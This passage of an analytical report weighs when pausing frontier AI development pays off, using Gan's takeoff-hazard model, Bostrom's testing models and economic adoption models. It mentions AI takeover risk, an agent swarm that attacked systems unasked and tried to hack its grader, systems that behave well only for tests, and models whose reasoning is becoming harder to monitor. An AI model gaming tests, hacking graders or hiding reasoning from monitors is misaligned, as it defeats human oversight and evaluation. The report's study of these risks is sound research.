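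The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation from August 2026. The group supposes, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It had spent less than a week on the proposals, and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff will be and how hard it will be to make AI safe. Gan therefore presents the scenario as what the group's judgments imply, not as an estimate.

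Gan adds further assumptions. Computing power doubles every six months, and at full speed the leading developer uses half of it to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Half of the hazard is state hazard. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

### What one more month is worth

Suppose the developer stops improving its AI for a month and then continues exactly as it would have done. The existing system stays in use during that month, which adds w(t), the hazard of standing still. Meanwhile, researchers add m to the stock of knowledge, which reduces all later hazard by a fraction of about m. If A(t) is the hazard still ahead, this saves m × A(t). The month is worthwhile when

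m × A(t) > w(t).

At the start of the takeoff, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. Gan assumes that a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, which makes m about 0.086. The month then removes 0.119 of cumulative hazard and adds 0.002, for a net reduction of 0.117.

The break-even learning rate is w/A, or about 0.17% of later hazard a month (calculated here). Gan assumes a rate about 50 times as high. The table shows how the comparison changes during a takeoff at full speed. Its break-even rates and most of its other figures are calculated here from Gan's formulas.

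| Months into takeoff | Hazard still ahead | Hazard of standing still for a month | Break-even learning rate, per month | Net hazard saved by a month's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.17% | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.39% | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 1.4% | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 4.8% | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | 24% | −0.126 |

The value of waiting turns negative at month 15.9. Two thirds of the hazard remains at that point, but each further month with the existing system adds a hazard equal to almost a tenth of that. If the computing power freed by the pause goes to safety research, researchers learn 2.16 times as fast and waiting is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it all goes to customers, researchers learn at half the usual speed and waiting is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

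This is Binder's condition with w in place of the background extinction rate, so it also gives a break-even rate in percentage points. At the start, w is about 2.8% a year, 28 times Binder's figure. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, it has to fall by 0.06 percentage points a month, or 0.7 points a year, to justify waiting. At Gan's assumed learning rate, the risk falls by about 3 points in the first month (calculated here).

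The model leaves out deaths from ordinary causes, but including them would change little. If a loss of control killed everyone, adding the world's death rate to w would raise the initial break-even learning rate from 0.17% a month to 0.22%. Using Bostrom's constant hazard of 2.5% a year instead would raise it to 0.32% (the 0.22% and 0.32% figures are this report's calculations).

Doubts about the 75% don't affect the break-even learning rate much either. If the cumulative hazard is a tenth as large, w and A both shrink to a tenth, so their ratio stays the same. The break-even rate depends far more on how the danger is divided between present and future systems. If it were all state hazard, spread evenly over the 18 months, the break-even rate at the start would be 5.4% a month (calculated here). Waiting is so attractive early in the scenario because the first system is nearly harmless compared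 with the last. Danger that continued after the takeoff would add to A and strengthen the case for waiting.

### A pause of one year

During a longer pause, the hazard of standing still falls as researchers learn. A 12-month pause at the start is therefore equivalent to about 7.5 months at the initial rate, and reduces cumulative hazard by 7.5 × 0.117, or about 0.875. This lowers the total from 1.386 to 0.511 and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

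However, the 40% is an input. The AI Futures Project supposed that regulation could reduce the risk to "around 40%", and Gan chose the learning rate of 8.3% so that a year's pause would have that effect. But the group was describing a system in which outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company and the government would cap it. Unlike a simple pause, such a cap would also push companies towards safer designs and closer monitoring.

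Gan also places the pause at the start of the takeoff, but the group cares most about slowing down late. If the year's pause came at month 12 instead, research would have to remove about 12.5% of later hazard a month to produce the same 40% (calculated here). The group has since come to oppose this kind of regulation for the time being. In December, Lifland favoured limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and linked to a post by the group explaining why risk assessments are not the right way to set the pace now.

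If the developer moves the computing power it was using for capability research to safety, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk to 15% instead of 40%. Gan did not choose the inputs to produce this figure, but it depends on the 8.3% and on an assumption about diminishing returns, under which safety research gets 11 times as much computing power but progresses only 2.16 times as fast.

### Early and late pauses

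A later pause could be better if stronger AI made safety research more productive, or if lessons from early systems didn't fully apply to later ones. Gan tests both possibilities for a 12-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
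|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting for better research is clearly worthwhile only in the last case, and even there it gains three percentage points. Knowledge gained early protects every later stage. A late pause comes after some of the danger has passed, and it prolongs the use of a more dangerous system. Late pauses do somewhat better if the takeoff lasts 36 months. The best start is then month 21 if half the early knowledge fades, and month 26 if productivity also triples, which gains about six points over pausing at once.

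Bostrom's multiphase model favours late pauses because safety research speeds up far more in it than in Gan's test. The yearly reduction in risk jumps from 5% or 10% to 70%, which makes research 11 to 23 times as productive (calculated here), compared with three times in Gan's test. In Gan's main case, research removes 64% of later hazard a year from the beginning, so it is already almost as fast as in Bostrom's burst when the takeoff starts.

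Putting Bostrom's rates into Gan's scenario reverses the result. Suppose safety research removes 10% of later hazard per year during the first 12 months of the takeoff and 70% per year after that, with no extra computing power during a pause. A year's pause at the start then lowers the risk only from 75% to 72%, while one at month 12 lowers it to 48% (calculated here). The disagreement is therefore much more about how much researchers can learn from the first dangerous systems than about whether existing systems are dangerous.

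The disagreement is also narrower than the words "early" and "late" suggest. Gan's earliest pause begins when AI can already do all of a company's software engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates for this between 2027 and 2030. Gan's result doesn't support pausing before then, when there might be less to learn.

Amodei's September essay on pacing supports the idea that alignment research becomes more productive as models become more capable. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can act as agents, deceive and cheat, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used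 the time to advance alignment.

Amodei is also worried about systems close to those in use now. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program grading its performance. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Such a takeover might not be an irreversible loss of control, but his forecast suggests that the risk of waiting could rise quickly.

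Gan correctly reports that Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety work. But Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he rejects a pause in his November essay. The falls to 40% and 15% apply to a complete halt in capability research, so they do not show what Amodei's proposals would achieve.

### Slowing down without learning

A slower takeoff can be more dangerous than a fast one if safety research achieves too little. The AI Futures Project lists several ways to slow AI development, and Gan compares them by setting the delay to one year for each rule that causes one. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off an initial 75% chance of catastrophe. A minus sign means the risk rises.

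| Rule | Learning as assumed | Half as productive | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 58.6 | 34.7 | 15.3 |
| Pause, with freed computing power going to safety | 54.8 | 35.0 | 20.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power going to customers | 12.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| More computing power for safety, taken from customers, without delay | 29.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
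| Monthly limit on risk | 10.5 | −20.8 | −24.5 |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 6.8 | −6.4 | −12.1 |

The last two rules do badly because they delay the takeoff mostly in its late stages, when the existing system is most dangerous. At full speed, the monthly risk doesn't reach Gan's limit until month 13. The developer then slows down and spends longer with a system close to that limit. If research is weak, the extra months add more risk than the research removes.

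The limit on risk also exposes a problem with the 40%. The AI Futures Project had this kind of regulation in mind, yet in Gan's simulation the limit leaves the risk at about 65%. Gan does not choose the best way for a company to comply, and the AI Futures Project expected companies to do more than slow down. Still, the model doesn't reproduce the judgment on which Gan based its learning rate.

The rule about older models resembles Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Gan sets the lag at 21 months, so the table isn't a forecast for Amodei's plan. Late delay does better in versions of the model where extra computing power makes safety research more productive, or where AI remains dangerous after the takeoff. In one of those versions, the rule about older models lowers the risk by 36 points.

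In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even when research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing and the developer then moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster. Bostrom and others worry about this kind of catch-up. It helps in Gan's model only because step hazard depends on the distance covered and not on the speed. If faster progress made each step more dangerous, the catch-up could raise the risk instead. Even in Gan's model, such a pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8.

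### A rival one year behind

The other danger of waiting is that a less careful developer takes the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China in AI capabilities by four to eight months. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of Chinese progress comes from learning from American models and algorithms. Gan uses that one-year estimate to limit delay, requiring that each level of capability arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

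A government might want to promise both that development will meet this deadline and that the danger will never exceed some monthly limit. The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month for each company as an example of such a limit. Gan uses about 1.6% for each of three companies, or a total hazard of 0.0492 a month.

Whether anyone can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Reducing it to the limit takes ln(57), or about 4.05, units of knowledge, which is nearly six halvings of the hazard. If the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the 18-month takeoff plus the 12-month delay. If research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan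 assumes, no one can keep both promises.

That minimum is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the final system. Gan also describes a plan that works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The developer devotes everything to safety for the first year, while its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the full-speed takeoff, one year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest continues to go to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. It is unknown whether any plan could succeed between 0.57 and 0.69.

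Keeping both promises requires much faster progress in safety research than justifying a short wait does. The minimum of 0.57 means removing about 4.8% of later hazard a month at the usual level of effort (calculated here), compared with the 0.17% that justifies waiting at the start. A government could therefore have good reason to delay even if it could not guarantee the result. A pause can also greatly lower the total risk and still break the monthly limit. The pause that lowers the risk to 15% breaks it, because meeting the limit by pausing would take 17.2 months of learning.

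A plan can stay within the limit and still be dangerous. Holding the hazard at the limit, 0.0492 a month, for 30 months would result in a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's plan is much safer because its hazard stays far below the limit for most of the period.

Delay would deprive customers of AI services. Gan measures the value of these services by the computing power customers get and the quality of the models running on it, with diminishing returns. Under the plan that works at a productivity of 0.69, customers lose 13% of that value over five years and all of it over the first two, because they get nothing until month 30. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. The five-year loss would then be 4.1%, although customers would still lose about half the value over two years, and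 the chance of catastrophe would be 8%. If the full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months, the five-year loss under the more cautious plan would rise from 13% to 43%.

Gan does not convert lost services into an equivalent amount of risk, so these figures give no break-even rate. They also count all services alike, from routine office work to medical research that might save lives.

People who agree that a rival limits the delay disagree about whether a year is enough. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's view as saying that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland wants a slowdown that lasts far longer than the lead, so he thinks it would probably require an agreement with China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants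 to delay superintelligence until 2040.

The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could also push the deadline back by years and potentially decades. It argues that even without one, slowing down while improving security might lengthen the US lead, because American companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. If China could steal a system soon after an American company built it, racing ahead would add little to that lead and would bring the most dangerous systems sooner.

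## When the risk and its rate of decline are unknown

Nobody knows today's catastrophe probability or the rate of safety progress. The break-even rates so far assume that the first is known, and the best waiting times assume that both are.

Uncertainty about the level of risk matters only if decision-makers can learn more before the launch and change their plans in response. If they can't, a risk that is equally likely to be 5% or 95% has the same break-even rate as a known risk of 50%, because the value of a launch in Bostrom's models falls linearly as P rises.

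### Tests during the pause

Bostrom adds safety tests to his multiphase model, in which safety work speeds up once a capable system exists and later slows down. The decision-maker doesn't know the system's risk, which could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely at first, so it averages 50%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. After each test, the decision-maker updates the odds of the seven levels by Bayes' rule and either launches or keeps waiting. The solution is therefore a policy that depends on the test results, rather than a fixed launch date.

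With no Phase 1, the first test comes about two months into the pause, when the average risk has fallen to 40%. The system has a 60% chance of passing. A pass lowers the estimated risk to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. After a second pass, about five months later, the estimate is 13% (all calculated here).

Before the first test, the average of the two possible estimates is still 40%, because there is a 60% chance of an estimate of 24% and a 40% chance of one of 64%. So nobody can count on a test to lower the risk. Only safety work lowers it, and the test helps show how much more of that work is needed.

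The table gives the average waits Bostrom reports for each true level of risk, counted from the start of Phase 2.

| Phase 1, and progress in the moderate stage | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, then 5% | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 4.9 years | 7.3 years | 8.6 years | 8.9 years |
| None, then 10% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years | 5.8 years | 6.1 years | 6.1 years |
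| 5 years at 5% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 4.7 years | 5.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 5 years at 10% | 4.7 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 4.8 years | 5.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 10 years at 5% | 5.1 months | 6.1 months | 10.5 months | 1.8 years | 3.1 years | 3.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 years at 10% | 3.9 months | 5.3 months | 9.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
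| 20 years at 5% | 3.9 months | 5.3 months | 9.2 months | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years at 10% | No wait | No wait | 1.9 months | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.2 months | 5.4 months |

Safe systems launch sooner than dangerous ones, but in the top three rows even a system with a 1% risk launches only after more than a year, because the decision-maker needs to see it pass some tests before trusting it.

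The last row doesn't fit the description of the model. Before any test, a decision-maker can't tell a 5% system from a 20% one, so they can't launch one immediately and hold the other back. The calculation probably also includes tests during Phase 1.

To show what testing adds, Bostrom compares these results with the best fixed pause for someone who starts with the same uncertainty but learns nothing.

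| Phase 1, and progress in the moderate stage | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, then 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| None, then 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 years at 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
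| 5 years at 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 10 years at 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 years at 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 years at 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 years at 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Testing shortens the average wait in four of the eight scenarios. The largest change is in the second, where the launch comes two years earlier on average and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Existing people still gain, because a system that keeps passing can be launched without the full pause designed for the average system. But future generations lose, because humanity's chance of success falls from about 84% to 83% (calculated here with Binder's background danger of 0.1% a year). A planner who counted future generations would use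 the same test results to launch later.

The waits without tests are also longer than they would be with the settings in the paper. Bostrom's appendix describes a risk-averse decision-maker, but his formulas produce the figures only with no risk aversion, 3% discounting and life after launch no better than before. With the settings from his earlier multiphase results, the best fixed pause in the first scenario would be 1.3 years rather than 3.9 (calculated here).

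He cautions against concluding much from the small gains in utility, which he attributes partly to infrequent and insensitive tests. In the first scenario, the tests come after about 2 months, 7 months, 1.7 years, 6 years and 17 years, because slower safety progress also means fewer tests. Someone who knew the true risk from the start would gain 5.8%, so even these few tests provide about three fifths of the value of perfect knowledge (calculated here). Real tests might also show researchers what to fix, which the model leaves out.

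A more serious limitation is that the model assumes a dangerous system can't behave well just for the test. If it could, it would pass as often as a safe one, so a pass would not be evidence of safety. Bostrom also notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. For a company that will launch regardless of the results, the only benefit of testing is a chance to improve the system.

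### When information is worth a year

A simpler example separates the value of information from the value of safety work. Suppose the risk is either 5% or 95%, with equal probability, and a perfect test would take a year to show which. The system gets no safer during that year. The figures in this example are calculated here from Bostrom's basic model.

If a successful launch gives people 1,400 more years on average, launching now is worth 700 years. If they wait for the test and it shows that the risk is 95%, launching is still worth 70 years, compared with 40 for never launching, so they launch anyway. Since they would launch after either result, the test is useless, and deaths during the wait lower the average to about 684 years.

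If success gives only 60 years, launching now is worth 30 years and never launching is worth 40. After the test, people would launch if the risk was 5%, for an average of 57 years, and refuse if it was 95%. Waiting for the test is worth about 48 years, more than either choice without it.

The test is worth a year's wait only if success gives less than about 560 years of life. With the actual death rate of 0.76% a year, the limit is a little over 700 years. In this example, a very long life after launch makes people less willing to wait to find out how dangerous the launch is.

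That conclusion depends on having nothing useful to do after a bad test result. Suppose instead that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and success again gives 1,400 years. Without a test, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years, which gives an average of 910 years. With the test, people would launch after one year if the result was good and wait about 14 more years if it was bad, which raises the average to about 1,046 years. A test that took five years would still raise the average to about 995 years. Information is therefore most valuable alongside safety work, because people can use it to decide how long to continue that work.

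### Economic models of learning before adoption

Economists have studied how quickly to adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Their models mostly concern damage that people survive, so they don't give a break-even rate for extinction risk. But they show how much the right speed of adoption depends on where information about the harm comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that information comes with time. A new technology raises growth but may have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster. If μ is the believed probability of a flaw and λ is the yearly rate at which a flaw would show itself, then each year without a disaster lowers μ at the rate

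λ × μ × (1 − μ).

When a disaster happens, some of the industries using the technology can't switch back. So it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance of a disaster is 20%, a flaw would take 20 years to appear on average, and half the industries using the technology would be unable to abandon it. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. No industry adopts it for the first 18 years in the slower-growth case or the first 9 in the faster one (calculated here). Faster growth delays full adoption because they assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

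If nothing goes wrong in the first year, the believed risk falls by 0.8 percentage points (calculated here), even though nothing has made the technology safer. This drop is similar in size to the break-even rates, but no one could have counted on it in advance. There was also a 1% chance that the disaster would come that year and raise the estimate to 100%, so the expected change in the estimate was zero, as with Bostrom's tests.

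Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) makes the opposite assumption about learning, that harm is discovered only through use. In its two-period model, wider use in the first period gives regulators a better chance of discovering any harm before the second. If they can reverse adoption, faster adoption is often better.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and would do damage of 4 if harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If people can't learn whether AI is harmful by using it, adoption is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 25%. If they can learn this and then stop using it, the limit rises to 39%. If adoption is permanent, full adoption in the first period is best only when the chance of harm is below 15%. At a 20% chance of harm, the best choice in the first period is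 full adoption if it is reversible and about 69% adoption if it is permanent. These figures are all calculated here from the model's payoffs, because two of the printed formulas don't match them.

A launch that could kill everyone is an extreme case of permanent adoption, because if it did, nobody would be left to use the information. Gans's argument for speed therefore applies to weaker systems whose failures people can survive and correct. He is mainly concerned with such harms, including job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats. Using weaker systems widely might reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but this would help with stronger systems only if they had the same problems.

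*Technology Speed Limits* combines both ways of learning and examines what a regulator should do when a company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. Of the policies the paper considers, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as it learns gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however far its interests are from society's. The company is more eager to expand than society is, so if it stays below the cap, it probably has a reason for caution that society would share. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon this policy later, which is not true of other policies that give the same guarantee.

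In the same paper, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo extend this to harms that people can reduce over time. A dangerous technology then becomes safe at a rate that is slower when people use it on a larger scale. An adaptive cap is still best, but its level depends on that rate, and they give no value for the rate.

### The rates that authors assume

In most of these models, the rate of safety progress matters even more than the level of risk, yet very little evidence supports the published figures for that rate. The table compares a selection of these figures with the break-even rates at the same starting risk, excluding models in which P means something else. Falls in risk and break-even rates are in percentage points per year, and most were calculated for this report.

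| Source and starting risk | Fall in the first year | Basis | Break-even, constant hazard of 2.5% | Break-even, actual death rate | Break-even, whole future with Binder's background risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, before capable systems exist, 50% | 2.5 to 5 | Illustration | 1.18 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| McAleese, 50% | 1 | Guess | 1.18 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Bostrom, before capable systems exist, 20% | 1 to 2 | Illustration | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
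| Open Philanthropy, 5% | 0.13 | Hypothetical example | 2.30 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Jones's spending model, 1% | 0.04 | Assumed effect of spending | 2.40 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

The assumed rates of decline range from 0.04 to 5 percentage points a year. Bostrom's rates at 50% risk justify waiting by every standard in the table, while Jones's rate doesn't justify it by any. In the other three rows, the answer depends on the death rate or on whether future generations count.

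McAleese explains his guess in more detail than most. His starting risk of 50% lies between 10%, Ord's estimate for the century with serious safety efforts, and 90%, which McAleese thinks possible with no safety work. His decline of one percentage point a year amounts to guessing that the alignment problem would take about 50 years to solve. He thinks an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough because the risks he compares differ by much more than that. This is reasonable for his comparison with asteroids and nuclear war, but it isn't precise enough to judge whether waiting benefits existing people. At 50% risk, a tenth of his rate is below both of their break-even rates, and ten times his rate is far above them.

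Gan's 8.3% a month and Houlden's 10% a year apply to other kinds of danger, and Carlsmith judges what rate would be enough without estimating the actual rate. None of these figures was measured. As Gan writes, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

When people don't know the rate of decline, the decision to wait one year depends on the expected fall in risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes either 30% of the remaining risk each year or none, with equal probability. The expected fall over the first year is 3 percentage points, more than the 1.93 needed, so waiting is worthwhile even though it may not reduce the risk at all.

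Waiting is worth even more if people can see whether safety work is succeeding. In calculations made here with Bostrom's constant hazard, launching at once gives an average of 1,120 years of life, and the best fixed wait, about 19 months, gives 1,136. If a year's work reveals the true rate of decline, people can launch after one year if there is no progress and after a little over three years if there is, which raises the average to 1,153. About half the benefit of waiting in this example therefore comes from being able to measure progress.

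### What makes the risk fall, and whether it could rise

Bostrom's basic model treats the risk as a function of time, but time does not reduce the risk by itself. Even the steady decline McAleese assumes depends on more researchers and more relevant work offsetting diminishing returns.

If progress depends on the amount of research, a pause helps only while the research continues. Suppose the risk is 20%, and safety work at full effort removes 10% of it a year. If a pause cut companies' income and they halved their safety research, the risk would fall by about 1 point a year instead of 2. That is too slow to justify waiting under Bostrom's constant hazard, but fast enough under the actual death rate (calculated here). Gan's model explicitly includes the amount of safety research, so a pause works much better in that model when the freed computing power goes to safety.

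If progress instead depends on access to stronger systems, pausing before those systems exist gains little, as in Bostrom's multiphase model. Both explanations could be true. One reason access matters, according to McAleese, is that an experiment on the wrong kind of AI may be irrelevant to the first superintelligence.

The risk could also rise while people wait. P is the danger of the system people would launch at that date, and a later system may be more capable and harder to control. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year but rising capability adds 5% to what remains, a risk of 20% falls by only 1.1 points in the first year (calculated here). If the two effects cancel out, the risk doesn't fall.

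When risk is rising and the break-even rate is positive, the best choice in these models is to launch immediately, before the danger gets worse. That would be sensible only if nobody could stop the systems from becoming more dangerous. If people could freeze capabilities and continue safety work, they would have a third option that the models' choice between launching and waiting leaves out. Evidence on safety progress is therefore most useful when it shows how safety changes at a given level of capability, as well as from one generation of systems to the next.

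### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some recent results suggest that safety research is making progress. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training looked quite different from the test. Training on documents about how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

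In the same experiments, training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits. Someone who looked only at the test scores would have concluded that risk had fallen a lot, when it may not have fallen at all.

Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, is less optimistic about how far such training carries over. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that only some kinds of training carry over, but it makes their best result a poor guide to how fast safety is improving overall.

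AI may also speed up the research itself. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten categories of failure, such as violating people's privacy, one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models without human direction. In every category, it found changes that improved the models' scores on public benchmarks for that failure without making the models less capable.

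This is some of the best evidence that safety progress could accelerate, and it supports the view that research during a late pause might be much more productive. But Claude was working on known failures that researchers could already measure. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The failures that matter most at a launch may have no benchmark, or a capable system may hide them.

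That second possibility has become more worrying. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who rely on reading what a model writes may therefore miss more of what it is doing. Lindsey's team is developing monitors that examine a model's internal activity instead. The UK AI Security Institute also concludes, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. This weakens the assumption behind Bostrom's tests, since people learn less from a pass when they can't see how the system passed.

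Good behaviour by today's models is also only indirect evidence about the risk of a launch. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. If alignment becomes harder as systems become more capable, the measured failures of each new model could decline for years while the chance of a catastrophic launch stayed the same or rose.

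None of this evidence, including the results on monitoring, measures how much the catastrophe probability falls or rises each year. The experiments measure how often particular models misbehave in particular situations, and no one has shown how to convert those rates into a chance that everyone dies. The evidence gives reason to revise a guess up or down, but researchers can reasonably disagree about how far.

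Even with better tests, the rate of decline would be hard to measure. Suppose researchers could independently repeat, as often as they liked, the ideal test from Bostrom's model, which a system fails exactly as often as its launch would cause a catastrophe. At a risk of 20%, the break-even rate with the actual death rate is 0.54 percentage points a year. Researchers would need about 85,000 tests at the start of the year and another 85,000 at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall of 1.93 points, the break-even rate with the constant hazard, they would need about 6,500 each time (calculated here).
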